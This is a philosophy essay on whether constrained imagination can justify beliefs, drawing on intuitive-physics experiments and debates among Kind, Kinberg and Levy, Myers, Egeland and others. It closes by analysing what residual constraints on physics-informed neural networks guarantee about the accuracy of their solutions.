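In 1980 McCloskey, Caramazza and Green asked university students to draw the path of a moving object in several situations. Over half showed striking misconceptions, including many who had taken physics courses. In the best-known task, students saw a diagram of a curved tube lying flat, viewed from above. They were asked to imagine a metal ball shooting out of one end and draw its path. Nothing pushes the ball sideways once it leaves the tube, so it travels in a straight line, but many students drew it continuing to curve. In *The Motor System Does Not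 Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, Jennings and Davies (2017) report that an average of about 36 per cent of answers in earlier studies were curved, and 49 per cent among people with no formal physics education.

The mistake depends a good deal on what comes out of the tube. In *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986) showed 80 students a real plastic tube coiled one and a half times. They asked each student to draw the paths that a ball and a stream of water would take on leaving it. Fifty-three students drew a straight path for the water, but only 31 did for the ball. Getting the water right first did not significantly improve their answers about the ball. A second experiment added a rifle with a curved barrel and found the same pattern. Some students said that a ball would pick up curvature from the tube but water would not.

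The same law of motion covers the water and the ball, so anyone with a suitable change constraint for one had what they needed for the other. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that the students were remembering garden hoses, and fell back on their mistaken ideas about physics only when no memory came to mind. If so, their success with the water is poor evidence that they could generally imagine motion correctly.

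Knowing the right law doesn't guarantee that it will guide the answer. Jennings and Davies describe an experiment in which Kozhevnikov and Hegarty gave a similar problem to physicists and non-physicists. When they had to answer as quickly as possible, both groups fell back on curved paths. A physicist could have wrongly cited Newton's first law to explain why their imagining was reliable, even though the law hadn't guided it on that occasion.

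How much these tasks reveal about imagination is debatable. A student who draws a curve may be applying a bad theory without picturing anything. Jennings and Davies had one group draw the path on paper, a second choose from a set of drawn paths beside a real spiral tube, and a third reach out to catch a real ball as it left the tube. The catchers were much more accurate than the others. So people have some grasp of the ball's motion that doesn't appear in their drawings, though it's unclear whether they can use it when they only imagine the ball.

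The results on collisions vary even more. James Todd and William Warren (1982) showed people two objects colliding and asked them to compare the masses. When both objects were moving beforehand, people were usually very accurate, answering correctly up to 95 per cent of the time in some conditions. When one was at rest, they tended to judge the moving object heavier even if it was lighter, and in some conditions they were right less than 30 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. These people were inferring the cause of a collision they had watched, which is quite different from imagining one. Still, Kinberg and Levy can fairly conclude that a few everyday successes don't establish much, since a small change in the task can affect accuracy this much.

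Later psychologists have tried to explain the successes and the errors together. On their "noisy Newtonian" models, people's intuitive physics approximates Newton's mechanics, but people are uncertain about the quantities involved, especially hidden ones such as mass. In Kind's terms, they roughly meet the change constraint, and their errors come from failing to meet the reality constraint. This is about the best support that psychology has given constraints, since it would explain why people are right in some cases and wrong in others, but it doesn't show that they are usually right. Myers had earlier cited a study of this kind, in which people judged whether towers of blocks would fall, as evidence that imagination is reliable. Kinberg and Levy answer that the subjects did as well as their uncertain information allowed, which may not be very well, and that researchers have tested the models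 on only a few kinds of task.

An experiment by Daniel Schwartz and Tamara Black (1999), which Myers describes, is more favorable to imagination. They asked people whether a narrow or a wide glass would need tilting further before water spilled. People told to imagine tilting the glasses did better than people who weren't, so whatever rules guided the imagining were better than the ones people used without it.

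### Gauker and Stuart on the constraints themselves

The worry so far has been that people might not meet Kind's constraints. Christopher Gauker doubts that any set of constraints could make imagination reliable, even if people met them. In *Imagination constrained, imagination constructed* (2024), he asks what makes an imagined course of events realistic rather than fantastic for the person imagining it. He considers two ways constraints might determine this.

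Constraints might make imagination reliable by dictating what comes next at every stage. This nearly works for a pool table, where the positions of the balls and the first stroke determine what follows, although most players don't know any rules that would determine it. It fails when something can enter from outside the imagined scene. A learner driver can realistically imagine a pedestrian stepping into the road, even though nothing in the scene so far required one.

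The constraints might instead only exclude some developments and permit the rest. Gauker asks us to imagine a leaf drifting down from a tree. The constraints should allow it to take any number of paths, but not to shoot straight to the ground or turn into a frisbee. They should allow a goat in its pen to turn left or tug at a bush, but not to do a double flip or take up chess. He sees no way to write constraints that allow every ordinary event and exclude every bizarre one, except as an endless list.

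Defenders can reply that Kind never proposed such a list. Myers reads the two constraints as ideals to aim at. Only the door, the walls and the crib matter to Imogen's question, so she doesn't need rules that cover every possible event in the nursery. Gauker also keeps constraints. On his alternative, people build realistic scenes from remembered perceptions by permitted operations, such as putting two people they have seen separately into one room, and the scenes must still conform to the constraints those people already have. He leaves most of those operations for later work.

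His objection still limits what constraints can explain. Someone who knows the shape of the leaf and the pull of gravity can rule out many landing places without being able to pick the right one. If they did pick it, citing gravity would not explain their success. Similarly, if an equation has many solutions, the fact that a neural network satisfies it does not explain why the network found the right one. Constraints explain a correct answer to the extent that they exclude the incorrect ones, so they explain success in the crib example but not in the leaf example.

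Stuart argues from the history of science that scientists have sometimes made progress by breaking the constraints philosophers recommend. Galileo asked people to imagine a heavy and a light lead weight tied together and dropped. If heavier things fall faster, the pair should fall faster than the heavy weight alone, because it weighs more, but also more slowly, because the light weight holds the heavy one back. Galileo concluded that all such objects fall at the same speed. The argument isn't valid, since his opponents could have denied that two weights tied together count as one object with one weight. Einstein imagined travelling alongside a beam of light and asked what it would look like. No eye could see it in the way required, and a person moving at that speed would explode, yet the exercise helped to inspire special relativity. Stuart expects that any rule for when scientists may break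 the constraints would have successful exceptions too.

One reply is to put these cases in the context of discovery. Einstein's pursuit of the light beam may have been a good way to find a theory without being a reason to believe it. Stuart considers a similar reply about Galileo, that later progress justified his imagining in retrospect, and objects that later progress can't repair an invalid inference. But someone who assigns the imagining to discovery doesn't need it to be repaired, because they can say that it never justified the conclusion by itself.

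Defenders can also reply that the reality constraint covers only relevant respects, and that the traveller's fate has no bearing on what Einstein wanted to know about light. This is reasonable, but it raises the same difficulty that Beisbart found in Humphreys's definition of opacity, because somebody has to decide what is relevant. That is easy with a crib, but at the edge of physics the scientist may be imagining the case partly to find out what is relevant. Carter faces this difficulty, having already applied Kind's constraints to physics in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Thought Experiments in Physics* (2023). Stuart accepts that constraints help in particular contexts, and admits that nobody explicitly claims they account for every success.

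### From a constraint to a record of success

Kind's general answer to evidence of error is that philosophers hold imagination to an impossibly high standard. Perception misleads people too, and nobody rejects it for that. She also regards imagining as a skill, and in *Learning to Imagine* (2022) she discusses how people might train it. Myers reports that, in many studies, practice makes people more reliable at imagining. He adds that people base many ordinary beliefs about space, physical events and one another on imagination. If imagination could never justify a belief, he argues, a large share of what we think we know would be unjustified.

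These are good replies to anyone who wants to dismiss imagination altogether, but they help less with a particular bad result. Being right 95 per cent of the time is compatible with justification on most views, but being right less than 30 per cent is not. Someone who learns that they are this bad at judging a certain kind of collision has a defeater for their next judgement of that kind, however well they do with cribs.

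Neither side makes a general claim about how reliable imagination is. Myers thinks nobody is in a position to make one, because too much depends on the subject, the setting and the imaginer's skill. Kinberg and Levy say that if imagining works as a rule of thumb, people have to assess it case by case. Imogen would do this by comparing what she imagined with what happened when she moved furniture into other rooms. If she was usually right, her measurements help to explain why, and they suggest that she will be right about the crib too. But the students with the coiled tube also had the facts, and most of them predicted the ball's path incorrectly.

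## Is there a middle position between open reasoning and a closed box?

Imogen can say how wide the nursery door is, but she may not know why the door she imagined stopped when it reached the crib. In *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited*, Kinberg and Levy argue that this is a problem for defenders of constrained imagination, however they describe what she did.

### The dilemma

Perhaps Imogen follows her constraints explicitly. She keeps in mind her measurements and the fact that solid things stop one another, and works out what will happen. If so, she has reasoned from the hypothesis that the crib is there to the conclusion that the door won't open fully. People can learn things this way, but her conclusion is justified because she applied the right principles properly. The pictures in her head add no more justification than a sheet of paper would if she had drawn a plan on it. We don't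 talk about "knowledge via paper" when someone does a calculation in pencil, and Kinberg and Levy see no better reason to talk about knowledge via the imagination.

Or perhaps she doesn't follow the constraints explicitly. Something in her mind makes the door stop, but she can't say what. Kinberg and Levy hold that the constraints then "remain mysterious", and that her defenders must again argue that the black box is reliable, which the experiments with tubes and collisions make hard to do.

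Kinberg and Levy recognise only two grounds for trusting a computer simulation: confidence in the theory behind its code and a record of success. These match the two halves of the dilemma.

The dilemma is especially awkward for Carter, whose account of constraints comes from the same passage. Kinberg and Levy suggest understanding constraints as "explicit, intentionally-followed 'algorithms'", and immediately argue that such constraints turn imagining into ordinary reasoning. Carter quotes the description when introducing the constraints-based approach, but not the objection. If the constraints are explicit and settle the answer, the person knows everything relevant about how they reached it, so there is no black box left to overcome. If the constraints are hidden, Carter needs the kind of argument that the draft dismisses as a non-starter. Overcoming a black box without eliminating it requires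 a middle position, in which people know the constraints well enough to explain why a process is reliable but don't know the process well enough to follow it.

Carter's other remarks suggest a middle position. Carter describes a student who imagines whether a professor will give their paper a good grade, guided by beliefs and dispositions about the professor. Carter also quotes Myers's view that constraints "causally affect how the imagination unfolds". A disposition can do that without being an algorithm that anyone intentionally follows. The draft therefore contains two ideas of a constraint, and only the intentionally followed algorithm makes imagining a case of explicit reasoning.

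### What if only justified reliance matters?

Kinberg and Levy object that explicit constraints leave imagination with nothing *distinctive* to contribute. Myers notes that they concede that imagination sometimes justifies beliefs, and deny only that it is indispensable for justification. Whether it is indispensable hardly matters to Imogen in the shop. If she reasoned well with the help of pictures, she can rely on the answer, and Kinberg and Levy would agree. This half of the dilemma therefore doesn't count against justified reliance.

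They anticipate that defenders might settle for this, and reply that it would amount to relabelling hypothetical reasoning. That is a fair reply to Williamson and Kind, who promised something more surprising. Carter asks only whether people may rely on the output, but the argument still requires imagining to be opaque, because the draft uses imagining as a model for relying on opaque networks. An account of why people may trust reasoning they can follow would do little to justify relying on those networks.

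Myers adds that people may need imagination in practice even if they could do without it in principle, because it lets them try out situations that would be too demanding to investigate in other ways. He also points out that the availability of a better method doesn't justify a belief formed by imagining. If Imogen never did the subtraction, the fact that she could have done it doesn't justify her belief.

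Kinberg and Levy themselves think imagination can contribute to knowledge by supplying alternatives. Scientists often accept a hypothesis because they have ruled out its rivals, so they should be less confident if they have probably failed to think of some. Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that scientists regularly miss rivals in this way. Imagining the missing rivals takes creativity and some consistency, but the rivals don't have to be true. Imagination can therefore help justify a hypothesis without being reliable, but this role wouldn't entitle Imogen to buy the crib.

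Explicit reasoning and mystery may not be the only options. In their notes, Kinberg and Levy help to exclude a middle position by assuming that constraints, together with the starting scene, *determine* the outcome. They remark that "constraint" seems too weak a word for this. In the ordinary sense, a constraint only limits the outcome. Imogen may deliberately hold her measurements fixed while something she can't describe swings the door, so her imagining is partly open and partly closed. Kinberg and Levy can still ask why she should trust whatever swings the door, and the fixed measurements don't explain that. But there is less to explain, and she can rule out one common source of error herself.

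They also assume that if a simulation isn't transparent in the required way, confidence in it can come only from evidence that it is reliable. This doesn't hold if transparency means being able to follow the computation. Meteorologists can't follow every step behind a forecast, but they know the equations for the movement of air and have reasons to think that the program solves them approximately. Those reasons support the forecast before anyone has checked it against the weather. Duede also allows this kind of reliance.

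Kinberg and Levy could answer that by "understanding" they meant knowing the equations and the method. In that case they accept that someone can understand a process well enough to trust it while most of its steps remain unknown, which is what Carter means by overcoming a black box. A middle position is therefore possible, at least for simulations. Imagination is a harder case because nobody wrote the rules that govern how Imogen's door swings, so psychologists have to discover them.

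### Forward models and generative models

Langland-Hassan, in *On Choosing What to Imagine*, tries to say what such rules might be. People could learn nothing from imagining if they chose every stage of it, and they couldn't use it to answer their question if they chose nothing. He proposes that an intention starts the imagining, that "lateral constraints" then determine how each stage leads to the next, and that the person occasionally steps in with a new intention. With the couch, someone might decide to tilt it, see where the far end goes, and then decide to turn it. He calls this "continuously guided conditional reasoning". The person chooses the questions but doesn't produce each answer by a rule they could state.

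He draws on research on forward models to explain imagining in pictures. These are mechanisms that predict the sensory effects of a movement so that the brain can compare them with what happens. When someone reaches for a cup, a forward model predicts how their hand will look and feel a moment later. If the same mechanism can run without the movement, it could supply the next stage of an imagined reach. This would help explain why such imaginings are reliable, since every real movement gives the brain a chance to correct its predictions. The person reaching for the cup need not know any of this explanation, even though scientists would.

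Kinberg and Levy accept that people predict the effects of movements they are making, but want separate evidence that people can do so when they only imagine moving. They also doubt that this would count as imagining. Their most important objection is that a forward model of the body covers too little, since a rock can roll down a mountain without anybody touching it. Similarly, a person may imagine their own arms lifting the couch, but whether the couch clears the doorway depends on its shape.

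Daniel Williams's proposal is not limited to the imaginer's own body. According to Myers, Williams argues that imaginings automatically develop according to generative models in the perceptual system. A generative model represents how things in the world cause sensory input. The brain uses it in perception to infer a probable cause from that input, and can use it in imagination to predict a probable effect from a cause. The same sort of model could therefore cover the rock and the couch.

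Williams appeals to the "noisy Newtonian" research on intuitive physics. If psychologists knew a person's generative model well enough, they could explain how reliable the person is even if nobody knew how neurons do the calculation. The explanation depends on what the model contains, not just on the person having one, because someone whose model makes balls keep curving after they leave a tube has a generative model too. Psychologists have so far worked out the contents for only a few kinds of task.

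### What a mental picture adds

In an earlier paper, Myers instead describes imagination as a way of reasoning that combines beliefs, memories and perceptions in a single episode. Kinberg and Levy reply that this may describe how imagination would produce knowledge if it did, but gives no reason to think that it does. Myers's later account is more specific about what this combination achieves.

In *How Imagination Informs*, Myers describes Daisy, who wants to know which of her friends Mario and Luigi is taller. She has never seen them together, so she pictures them side by side and concludes that Luigi is. Myers thinks she can learn something new this way because mental pictures are at least partly *analog*, meaning that relations between the representations correspond to relations between the things they represent. In a mercury thermometer, for example, a taller column represents a higher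 temperature, while the digits on an electronic thermometer have no such relation to one another.

Myers argues that analog representations contain information about relations that nobody had to add separately. He imagines a map of the United States with pins showing where four friends live. When a fifth friend, Evan, puts a pin in Ohio, the map also shows that he lives north of Andrew in Texas, and nearer to David in Pennsylvania than to Chris in Nebraska. A reader with only a list of who lives in which state would have to work this out from other knowledge.

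Some evidence suggests that mental pictures work like this. In 1971, researchers asked people to judge whether two objects shown at different angles had the same shape. The further one object had to be turned to match the other, the longer people took. Other researchers found that people take longer to scan between two points in an imagined picture when the points are further apart. Visual imagining also activates parts of the brain's visual cortex that preserve the layout of the retina. Myers acknowledges that critics have questioned each kind of evidence, but thinks that the evidence as a whole strongly supports his view.

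If he is right, we can explain why Daisy is reliable without knowing much about her brain. Suppose she pictures both friends to the same scale and gets each height wrong by at most *e*. Write *m* for the imagined heights and *h* for the real ones. Then:

if *m*(Luigi) − *m*(Mario) > 2*e*, then *h*(Luigi) > *h*(Mario).

If Daisy pictures each height with an error of up to 3 centimetres, then at worst she pictures Luigi 3 centimetres too tall and Mario 3 centimetres too short. So if Luigi looks more than 6 centimetres taller, he is taller. She should be careful when they look nearly the same height. Daisy could give a rough version of this explanation herself, by saying that she remembers roughly how tall each of them is and pictured them standing on the same floor. She still can't say how her mind put the two memories together.

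Kinberg and Levy might count Daisy's imagining as reasoning, since they say in a note that their argument also applies to changes in mental images that aren't formal inferences. But if they do, reasoning includes processes whose steps the reasoner can't state, so calling her imagining "reasoning" doesn't show that it is open to her.

This seems to me the clearest middle position for imagination, but it covers only some questions.

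The analog format of a mental picture explains why relations within a scene come out right, but not why the scene changes in the right way, since a picture of a ball curving through the air is just as analog as one of a ball going straight.

### Constraints that only imagination can use

Miyazono and Tooming (2023), in *Imagination as a generative source of justification*, look for the missing rules in psychological research on how people understand objects. They claim that prior representations guide some imaginings, and that other ways of forming beliefs, such as inference, can't access these representations. Tooming and Miyazono (2024), in *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory*, restate the argument with an example of Kind's, in which a man they call Sam uses his imagination to judge whether his piano will fit where his couch is. The likely constraints include principles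 of core cognition: objects move as connected wholes, follow unbroken paths and don't affect one another at a distance.

As evidence, Miyazono and Tooming cite studies in which people answer a question about moving objects correctly when they imagine the situation but wrongly when they get a verbal version. The knowledge seems to become available only when people imagine. However, failing the verbal version shows only that people didn't use the knowledge on that occasion, not that they couldn't. An engineer can state that solid objects block one another and reason from that fact. Miyazono and Tooming could reply that the engineer has learned a separate belief with the same content.

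Boardman and Schoonen developed a similar idea in October 2025, but to explain how people know what is possible rather than what is actually the case. They argue that imagination inherits principles, such as that objects are solid, because it simulates the processes people use to understand real objects. In a 1986 experiment they describe, infants of six and eight months were surprised when a toy car seemed to roll through a block standing on its track. Since people don't choose these principles, Boardman and Schoonen compare learning from imagination to cashing a check, in contrast to Langland-Hassan's image of handing yourself a dollar.

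This offers an explanation that Imogen couldn't give. The door she imagined stopped because her mind treats doors and cribs as solid. Real doors and cribs are solid too, so a psychologist can use the principle to explain why she was right without knowing how her brain applies it. Kinberg and Levy were therefore wrong to treat every constraint that people don't follow explicitly as a mystery. But the principles don't explain much beyond cases like this one. A ball leaving a coiled tube can stay in one piece and follow an unbroken path whether it curves or goes straight, so the principles don't determine which it will do.

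Imogen may not even need the psychologist. She already knows that doors don't pass through cribs, and she can notice whether the door in her mind did. Checking an imagined scene against a known fact doesn't require knowing how the mind produced the scene. But this check catches only errors that show up in the picture. If she has imagined the door a few centimetres too narrow, everything may look fine.

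### Where does the justification come from?

Miyazono and Tooming go beyond explaining reliability and argue that imagination can *generate* justification. If only imagination can use the constraints that guide Sam, he had no justification for believing that the piano would fit until he imagined it.

Egeland (2024), in *Imagination Cannot Generate Empirical Justification or Knowledge*, argues that imagining never generates new justification, whether or not appropriate constraints guide it. Without such constraints, the person is making things up, and the imagining doesn't present its content as true. With them, the imagining only draws out information that the person already had. In his example, a parent wonders what their child is doing at ten o'clock on a Monday, remembers that there is a geography test then, and imagines the child getting ready for it, probably a bit nervous. Egeland thinks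 the parent's memories justify the belief, and the imagining helps the parent see what those memories support.

Egeland relies on a distinction between having justification for a belief and holding the belief justifiably. Someone who has heard on the evening news that murder rates have risen has justification to believe it, even if they don't believe it. Philosophers call this *propositional* justification. If the person then believes it on the basis of the report, their belief has *doxastic* justification. He thinks imagination helps people get from propositional to doxastic justification, so he calls it an "epistemic enabler".

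Myers compares imagining to working through a long mathematical proof. Nobody can justifiably jump from the axioms to a difficult theorem, so the steps in between seem to add something. Egeland replies that the axioms supported the theorem all along, and that the proof only lets the mathematician use that support.

Hidden constraints are harder for Egeland to accommodate, because it is odd to say that the principles guiding Sam's imagining already gave him justification if he couldn't have reasoned from them. Egeland answers that Sam doesn't have to be able to bring them to mind, as long as an ideally rational version of Sam, with the same evidence and constraints, would believe that he had them. Miyazono and Tooming ask instead whether any process Sam actually has, apart from imagination, could have led him to a justified belief. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends partly on what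 propositional justification is. More experiments on mental simulation are unlikely to settle that, since each side could accept the results and still disagree about what it takes to have a reason.

Carter doesn't need to take a side, because Sam can have a justified belief on either view. But the dispute reveals a difficulty for Carter. The more thoroughly the constraints are hidden from Sam's reasoning, the stronger the case that imagination gives him something new, but the less he can say about why he is reliable. Egeland's ideal version of Sam could say more, but that doesn't help the actual Sam decide whether to move the piano.

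A hidden constraint may also make people right about one thing and wrong about another. Tooming and Miyazono extend their argument to memory using an experiment by Strickland and Keil (2011), who showed people videos of someone kicking a ball. Some videos left out the moment when the foot touched the ball. When these videos then showed the ball flying away, people wrongly reported seeing the contact in 74 per cent of responses, compared with 51 per cent when the videos then showed something irrelevant. Memory seems to fill in what must have happened, so people can be right that the foot hit the ball but wrong that they saw it.

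Explaining why someone is accurate doesn't always show that they are justified. In *The Epistemic Status of the Imagination* (2021), Myers argues that imaginings can themselves be justified or unjustified. Suppose Imogen imagined a crib, guessed its size and happened to get it right. A psychologist could explain why her imagining was accurate, but she would have no good reason to trust it.

How much of the dilemma remains depends on who has to know the constraints. Carter says "we" can appeal to them to explain why imagination is reliable. If "we" includes psychologists, people have begun to overcome the black box for questions like Imogen's and Daisy's, though not for most questions about how things move. If "we" means the person imagining, Daisy can offer a rough explanation, and Imogen can cite her measurements and the solidity of the crib. Sam may only be able to say that he pictured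 the piano carefully and has usually been right about furniture.

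## What do constraints on a neural network guarantee?

Engineers who train a physics-informed neural network can state its constraints exactly, because they wrote them into the training as equations. This makes these networks a cleaner test of Carter's proposal than imagination is, since Sam can't state the principles that keep his imagined piano solid. With the network's constraints known, we only have to ask whether they make its output likely to be right.

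The name comes from *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017), which describes networks that learn from data "while respecting any given law of physics". Carter relies on the 2019 journal version and on a 2021 review by Karniadakis and colleagues, *Physics-informed machine learning*. Carter quotes the review's claim that such methods "can provide accurate and physically consistent predictions" even outside the range of the data. But a network can "respect" a law in two quite different ways.

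### Penalties and built-in conditions

Suppose a quantity *u* always shrinks at a rate equal to its present size, and starts at 1:

*u*′ = −*u*, *u*(0) = 1.

The solution of this decay equation is *u*(*t*) = e^(−*t*). Engineers who didn't know that could train a network to approximate it. The network takes a time *t* and returns a number *u*(*t*), which depends on its parameters. The output varies smoothly with *t*, so a computer can also work out its slope, *u*′(*t*). Putting both into the equation gives the residual, the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equation at that time:

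*r*(*t*) = *u*′(*t*) + *u*(*t*).

If the network returns 0.5 at some moment with a slope of −0.3, for example, the residual there is 0.2.

Training adjusts the parameters to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. In a physics-informed network, one part of the loss is for data and the other for physics:

loss = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*u*(*t*ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ)² + *w* · (1/*M*) Σⱼ *r*(*s*ⱼ)².

The first sum compares the output with *N* measurements *u*ᵢ at times *t*ᵢ. The second adds up the squared residuals at *M* times *s*ⱼ, called collocation points, which the engineers choose. They need no measurements at these points, because the residual should be zero whatever the solution is. In the decay problem, the starting value might be the only data they have.

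The number *w* sets how much a violation of the equation counts compared with a poor fit to the data. Karniadakis and colleagues call such numbers weights and note that users can choose them. Carter takes these to be the network's own weights and counts the user's choice of them towards transparency, but knowing *w* does not reveal any of the network's parameters.

The physics part of the loss is a soft constraint. The network can still compute any function it could before, but training is less likely to settle on one that violates the equation. Similarly, a person who intends to picture the couch at its full two metres may not do so.

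A hard constraint does rule functions out. In 1998 Isaac Lagaris, Aristidis Likas and Dimitrios Fotiadis described how to build a starting value into the form of the answer. For the decay equation, engineers can write

*u*(*t*) = 1 + *t*·*N*(*t*),

where *N*(*t*) is now the network's raw output. At *t* = 0 the second term vanishes, so *u*(0) = 1 for every setting of the parameters, even before training. They can build in some physical laws in the same way. For a fluid moving in a plane, they can have the network produce a single function φ(*x*, *y*) and take (−∂φ/∂*y*, ∂φ/∂*x*) as the velocity. The inflow and outflow at each point then cancel, whatever φ is, so the model can't create or destroy fluid.

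Building in a whole equation is usually much harder. To build in the decay equation, the engineers would have to write down its solution, e^(−*t*), and then they wouldn't need a network. *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about practical problems. So in a typical physics-informed network, the hard constraints are things like starting values and symmetries, while the law of physics that Carter wants to cite is usually a soft constraint.

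### What a small residual proves

Suppose the engineers have trained the network for the decay equation, with the starting value built in, and have somehow established that the residual is never larger than 0.01 in size. Let δ(*t*) = *u*(*t*) − e^(−*t*) be the error. Since *u*′ = −*u* + *r*, the error satisfies

δ′ = −δ + *r*, δ(0) = 0.

Multiplying by e^*t* and integrating from 0 to *t* gives

δ(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(*t*−*s*)) *r*(*s*) d*s*,

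and therefore

|δ(*t*)| ≤ 0.01 (1 − e^(−*t*)) < 0.01.

The error stays below 0.01 at all times, whatever the parameters are. The engineers know the output is accurate without knowing how the network computes it.

Now take a different equation with the same starting value:

*u*′ = 5(*u* − cos *t*) − sin *t*, *u*(0) = 1.

Its solution is cos *t*. If δ is now the difference between the output and cos *t*, the same steps give δ′ = 5δ + *r*, and so

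|δ(*t*)| ≤ 0.01 (e^(5*t*) − 1)/5.

At *t* = 2 the right-hand side is about 44, while the true value is about −0.42. An error this large can occur. The function cos *t* + 0.002(e^(5*t*) − 1) starts at 1 and has a residual of exactly 0.01 throughout, yet it is wrong by about 44 at *t* = 2. To guarantee an error of no more than 0.01 at that time, the engineers would need a residual below about 0.0000023.

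The equations differ in stability. An error in the decay equation fades with time, while an error in the cosine equation grows about 148-fold per unit of time. In both cases the engineers know the law, have built in the starting value and have the same bound on the residual. To explain why the output is accurate, they also need to know whether small errors grow or fade.

They also need the bound to hold everywhere, but training checks the residual only at the collocation points. Suppose those points are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the residual for the decay equation is 10 sin²(10π*t*). The residual is zero at every collocation point, so the physics part of the loss is zero. Between the points the residual rises to 10, and by *t* = 1 the output is wrong by about 3.2, where the true value is 0.37. Adding points helps, but no finite number of them guarantees a bound without a limit on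 how fast the residual can change. If the residual changes by at most *K* per unit of time, is at most ε at the collocation points, and neighbouring points are *h* apart, then it is at most ε + *Kh*/2 between them.

Even a residual of zero everywhere means only that the output solves the equation. If the real quantity decays 10 per cent faster than the engineers assumed, an exact solution of their equation will be off by up to 0.035. *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) is about errors of this kind. They correspond to failures of Kind's reality constraint, as when Imogen correctly imagines how the door swings but gets the size of the room wrong.

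None of these calculations depends on a neural network having produced the solution. The bound for the decay equation would also hold for a function that somebody had guessed. The engineers can therefore trust a checked output for the same reason that mathematicians can trust the theorem about knots, since the support in both cases is independent of where the idea came from. Without the check, the engineers have to trust the training to produce a good solution.

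### When training misses the answer

Krishnapriyan and colleagues tested this on equations with known solutions. One was the convection equation, which describes a wave sliding sideways at speed β without changing shape:

∂*u*/∂*t* + β ∂*u*/∂*x* = 0, *u*(*x*, 0) = sin *x*.

The solution is sin(*x* − β*t*). They trained a network with four layers of 50 units, repeated each run from at least ten random starting points, and compared the outputs with the solution. The network did well on slow waves, but at speeds above 10 its relative error approached 100 per cent. Changing the weight on the physics penalty affected the error but didn't solve the problem.

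They then trained the same kind of network on a slow wave first and gradually raised the speed, starting each time from the parameters learned at the previous speed. The average relative error fell from 90 per cent to 2 per cent at a speed of 30, and from 96 per cent to 5 per cent at 40. For an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, they trained on one short stretch of time after another, and in the hardest case the error fell from 96 per cent to under 2 per cent.

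The network could therefore represent a good solution even when training failed to find one. The equation determines which answer is right, but it was the same in the failures and the successes, so it can't by itself explain why training sometimes found that answer.

Researchers disagree about why training fails. Krishnapriyan and colleagues think that the physics penalty makes the loss so rugged, as a function of the parameters, that training gets stuck where the loss is still high. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, argue that training often reduces the loss, but only at the collocation points. When they trained a network on a wave of speed 50, its output was almost zero over most of the region. Zero satisfies the convection equation because a flat surface has no slope in any direction. But the output has to violate the equation somewhere between the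 starting wave and the flat part, and in that zone the residual was small at the collocation points and large between them. They detected the problem by measuring the loss at 10,000 random points that they hadn't used in training.

To fix this, they penalise the slope of the residual as well as its size, which discourages the residual from jumping up between points. On the same convection problem, this reduced the average relative error to about 0.0005 per cent with 800 collocation points. The best earlier method they compared had an error of 0.6 per cent with more than 10,000 points.

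Their results also suggest that stability matters in practice. Without the extra penalty, a high-precision network had a loss of about 0.00001 and an average relative error of 2.7 per cent on a reaction equation. On a wave equation, its loss was four times as large, but its error was only 0.8 per cent. In the reaction equation, small errors grow at a rate of 5 wherever *u* is near zero, as they do in the cosine equation. This may partly explain the network's larger error there, though losses for different equations aren't strictly comparable.

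Reports of success also call for some caution. In 2024 Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve fluid-related equations. Of the 76 articles that claimed machine learning had outperformed a standard numerical method, 60 had used a weak baseline, such as a standard method that was slower than it needed to be.

In *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations*, Yang, Amoudruz and Koumoutsakos (2026) compared physics-informed networks with solutions built from polynomials and adjusted to reduce the same sort of residual. On each of three versions of a problem with a known solution, the polynomial method took less than a second, while the networks took between 159 and 872 seconds. Both were accurate almost to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. Since two such different representations were about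 equally accurate, the equation probably explains more of the accuracy here than anything peculiar to neural networks.

A smaller residual doesn't always mean a better answer. In one of the three versions, the network's residual was a sixth of the polynomials', but its error was nearly four times larger. Both were tiny, and rounding may account for some of the difference.

### Residuals small enough for a proof

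Physics-informed networks have produced their most impressive results on a problem whose solutions nobody knew in advance. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to its equations, develop a singularity, meaning an infinite velocity or gradient, in a finite time. Some singularities are unstable, so the slightest change in the starting conditions prevents them from forming. These are hard to find by simulating the fluid forward in time, because small numerical errors push the simulation off course.

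In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) looked directly for the final shape of the singularity. They used coordinates that shrink with the fluid's motion, so that the shape stands still, and trained networks to satisfy the resulting equations. They built in known symmetries and the way the solution fades far from the centre, then trained a second network to correct the first one's errors. They found new unstable singularities in equations for flow through porous materials and for fluids with a boundary. For a simpler one-dimensional model, they reduced the largest residual to about 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. In the other problems, it ranged from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁷.

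They had measured these residuals only on a grid of points, though a dense one, so they didn't take them as proof that the solutions existed. They wanted residuals small enough to serve as the starting point for a computer-assisted proof, and reported reaching this level for the one-dimensional model. The proof was still in preparation.

A toy example shows how such a proof can use a small residual. Add a squared term to the error equation from the decay problem:

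δ′ = −δ + δ² + *r*.

The first term pulls the error towards zero, while the squared term can drive it away. If the residual never exceeds 0.01 in size, an error that starts at zero never gets above about 0.0101. If the residual stays above 0.25, the error can grow without limit. The residual therefore has to be small compared with the pull. For a real fluid, most of the effort goes into finding that pull and proving that it is strong enough.

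Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou completed a proof of this type for a fluid with a boundary, using an approximate shape they had built from piecewise polynomials and other explicit functions. A critic found a discrepancy of about 10⁻⁵ in their data and thought it exceeded the accuracy they had claimed. In *A clarification on the distinction between nonlocal error and profile residual error*, Chen and Hou (2026) reply that he had measured the error in an auxiliary equation for the velocity, and that this error affects the residual only after multiplication by very small factors. They add that the residual is also different from the distance to an exact shape. Their proof shows that real solutions stay close enough to the approximate shape to form a singularity, and it neither needs nor establishes that there is an exact shape nearby.

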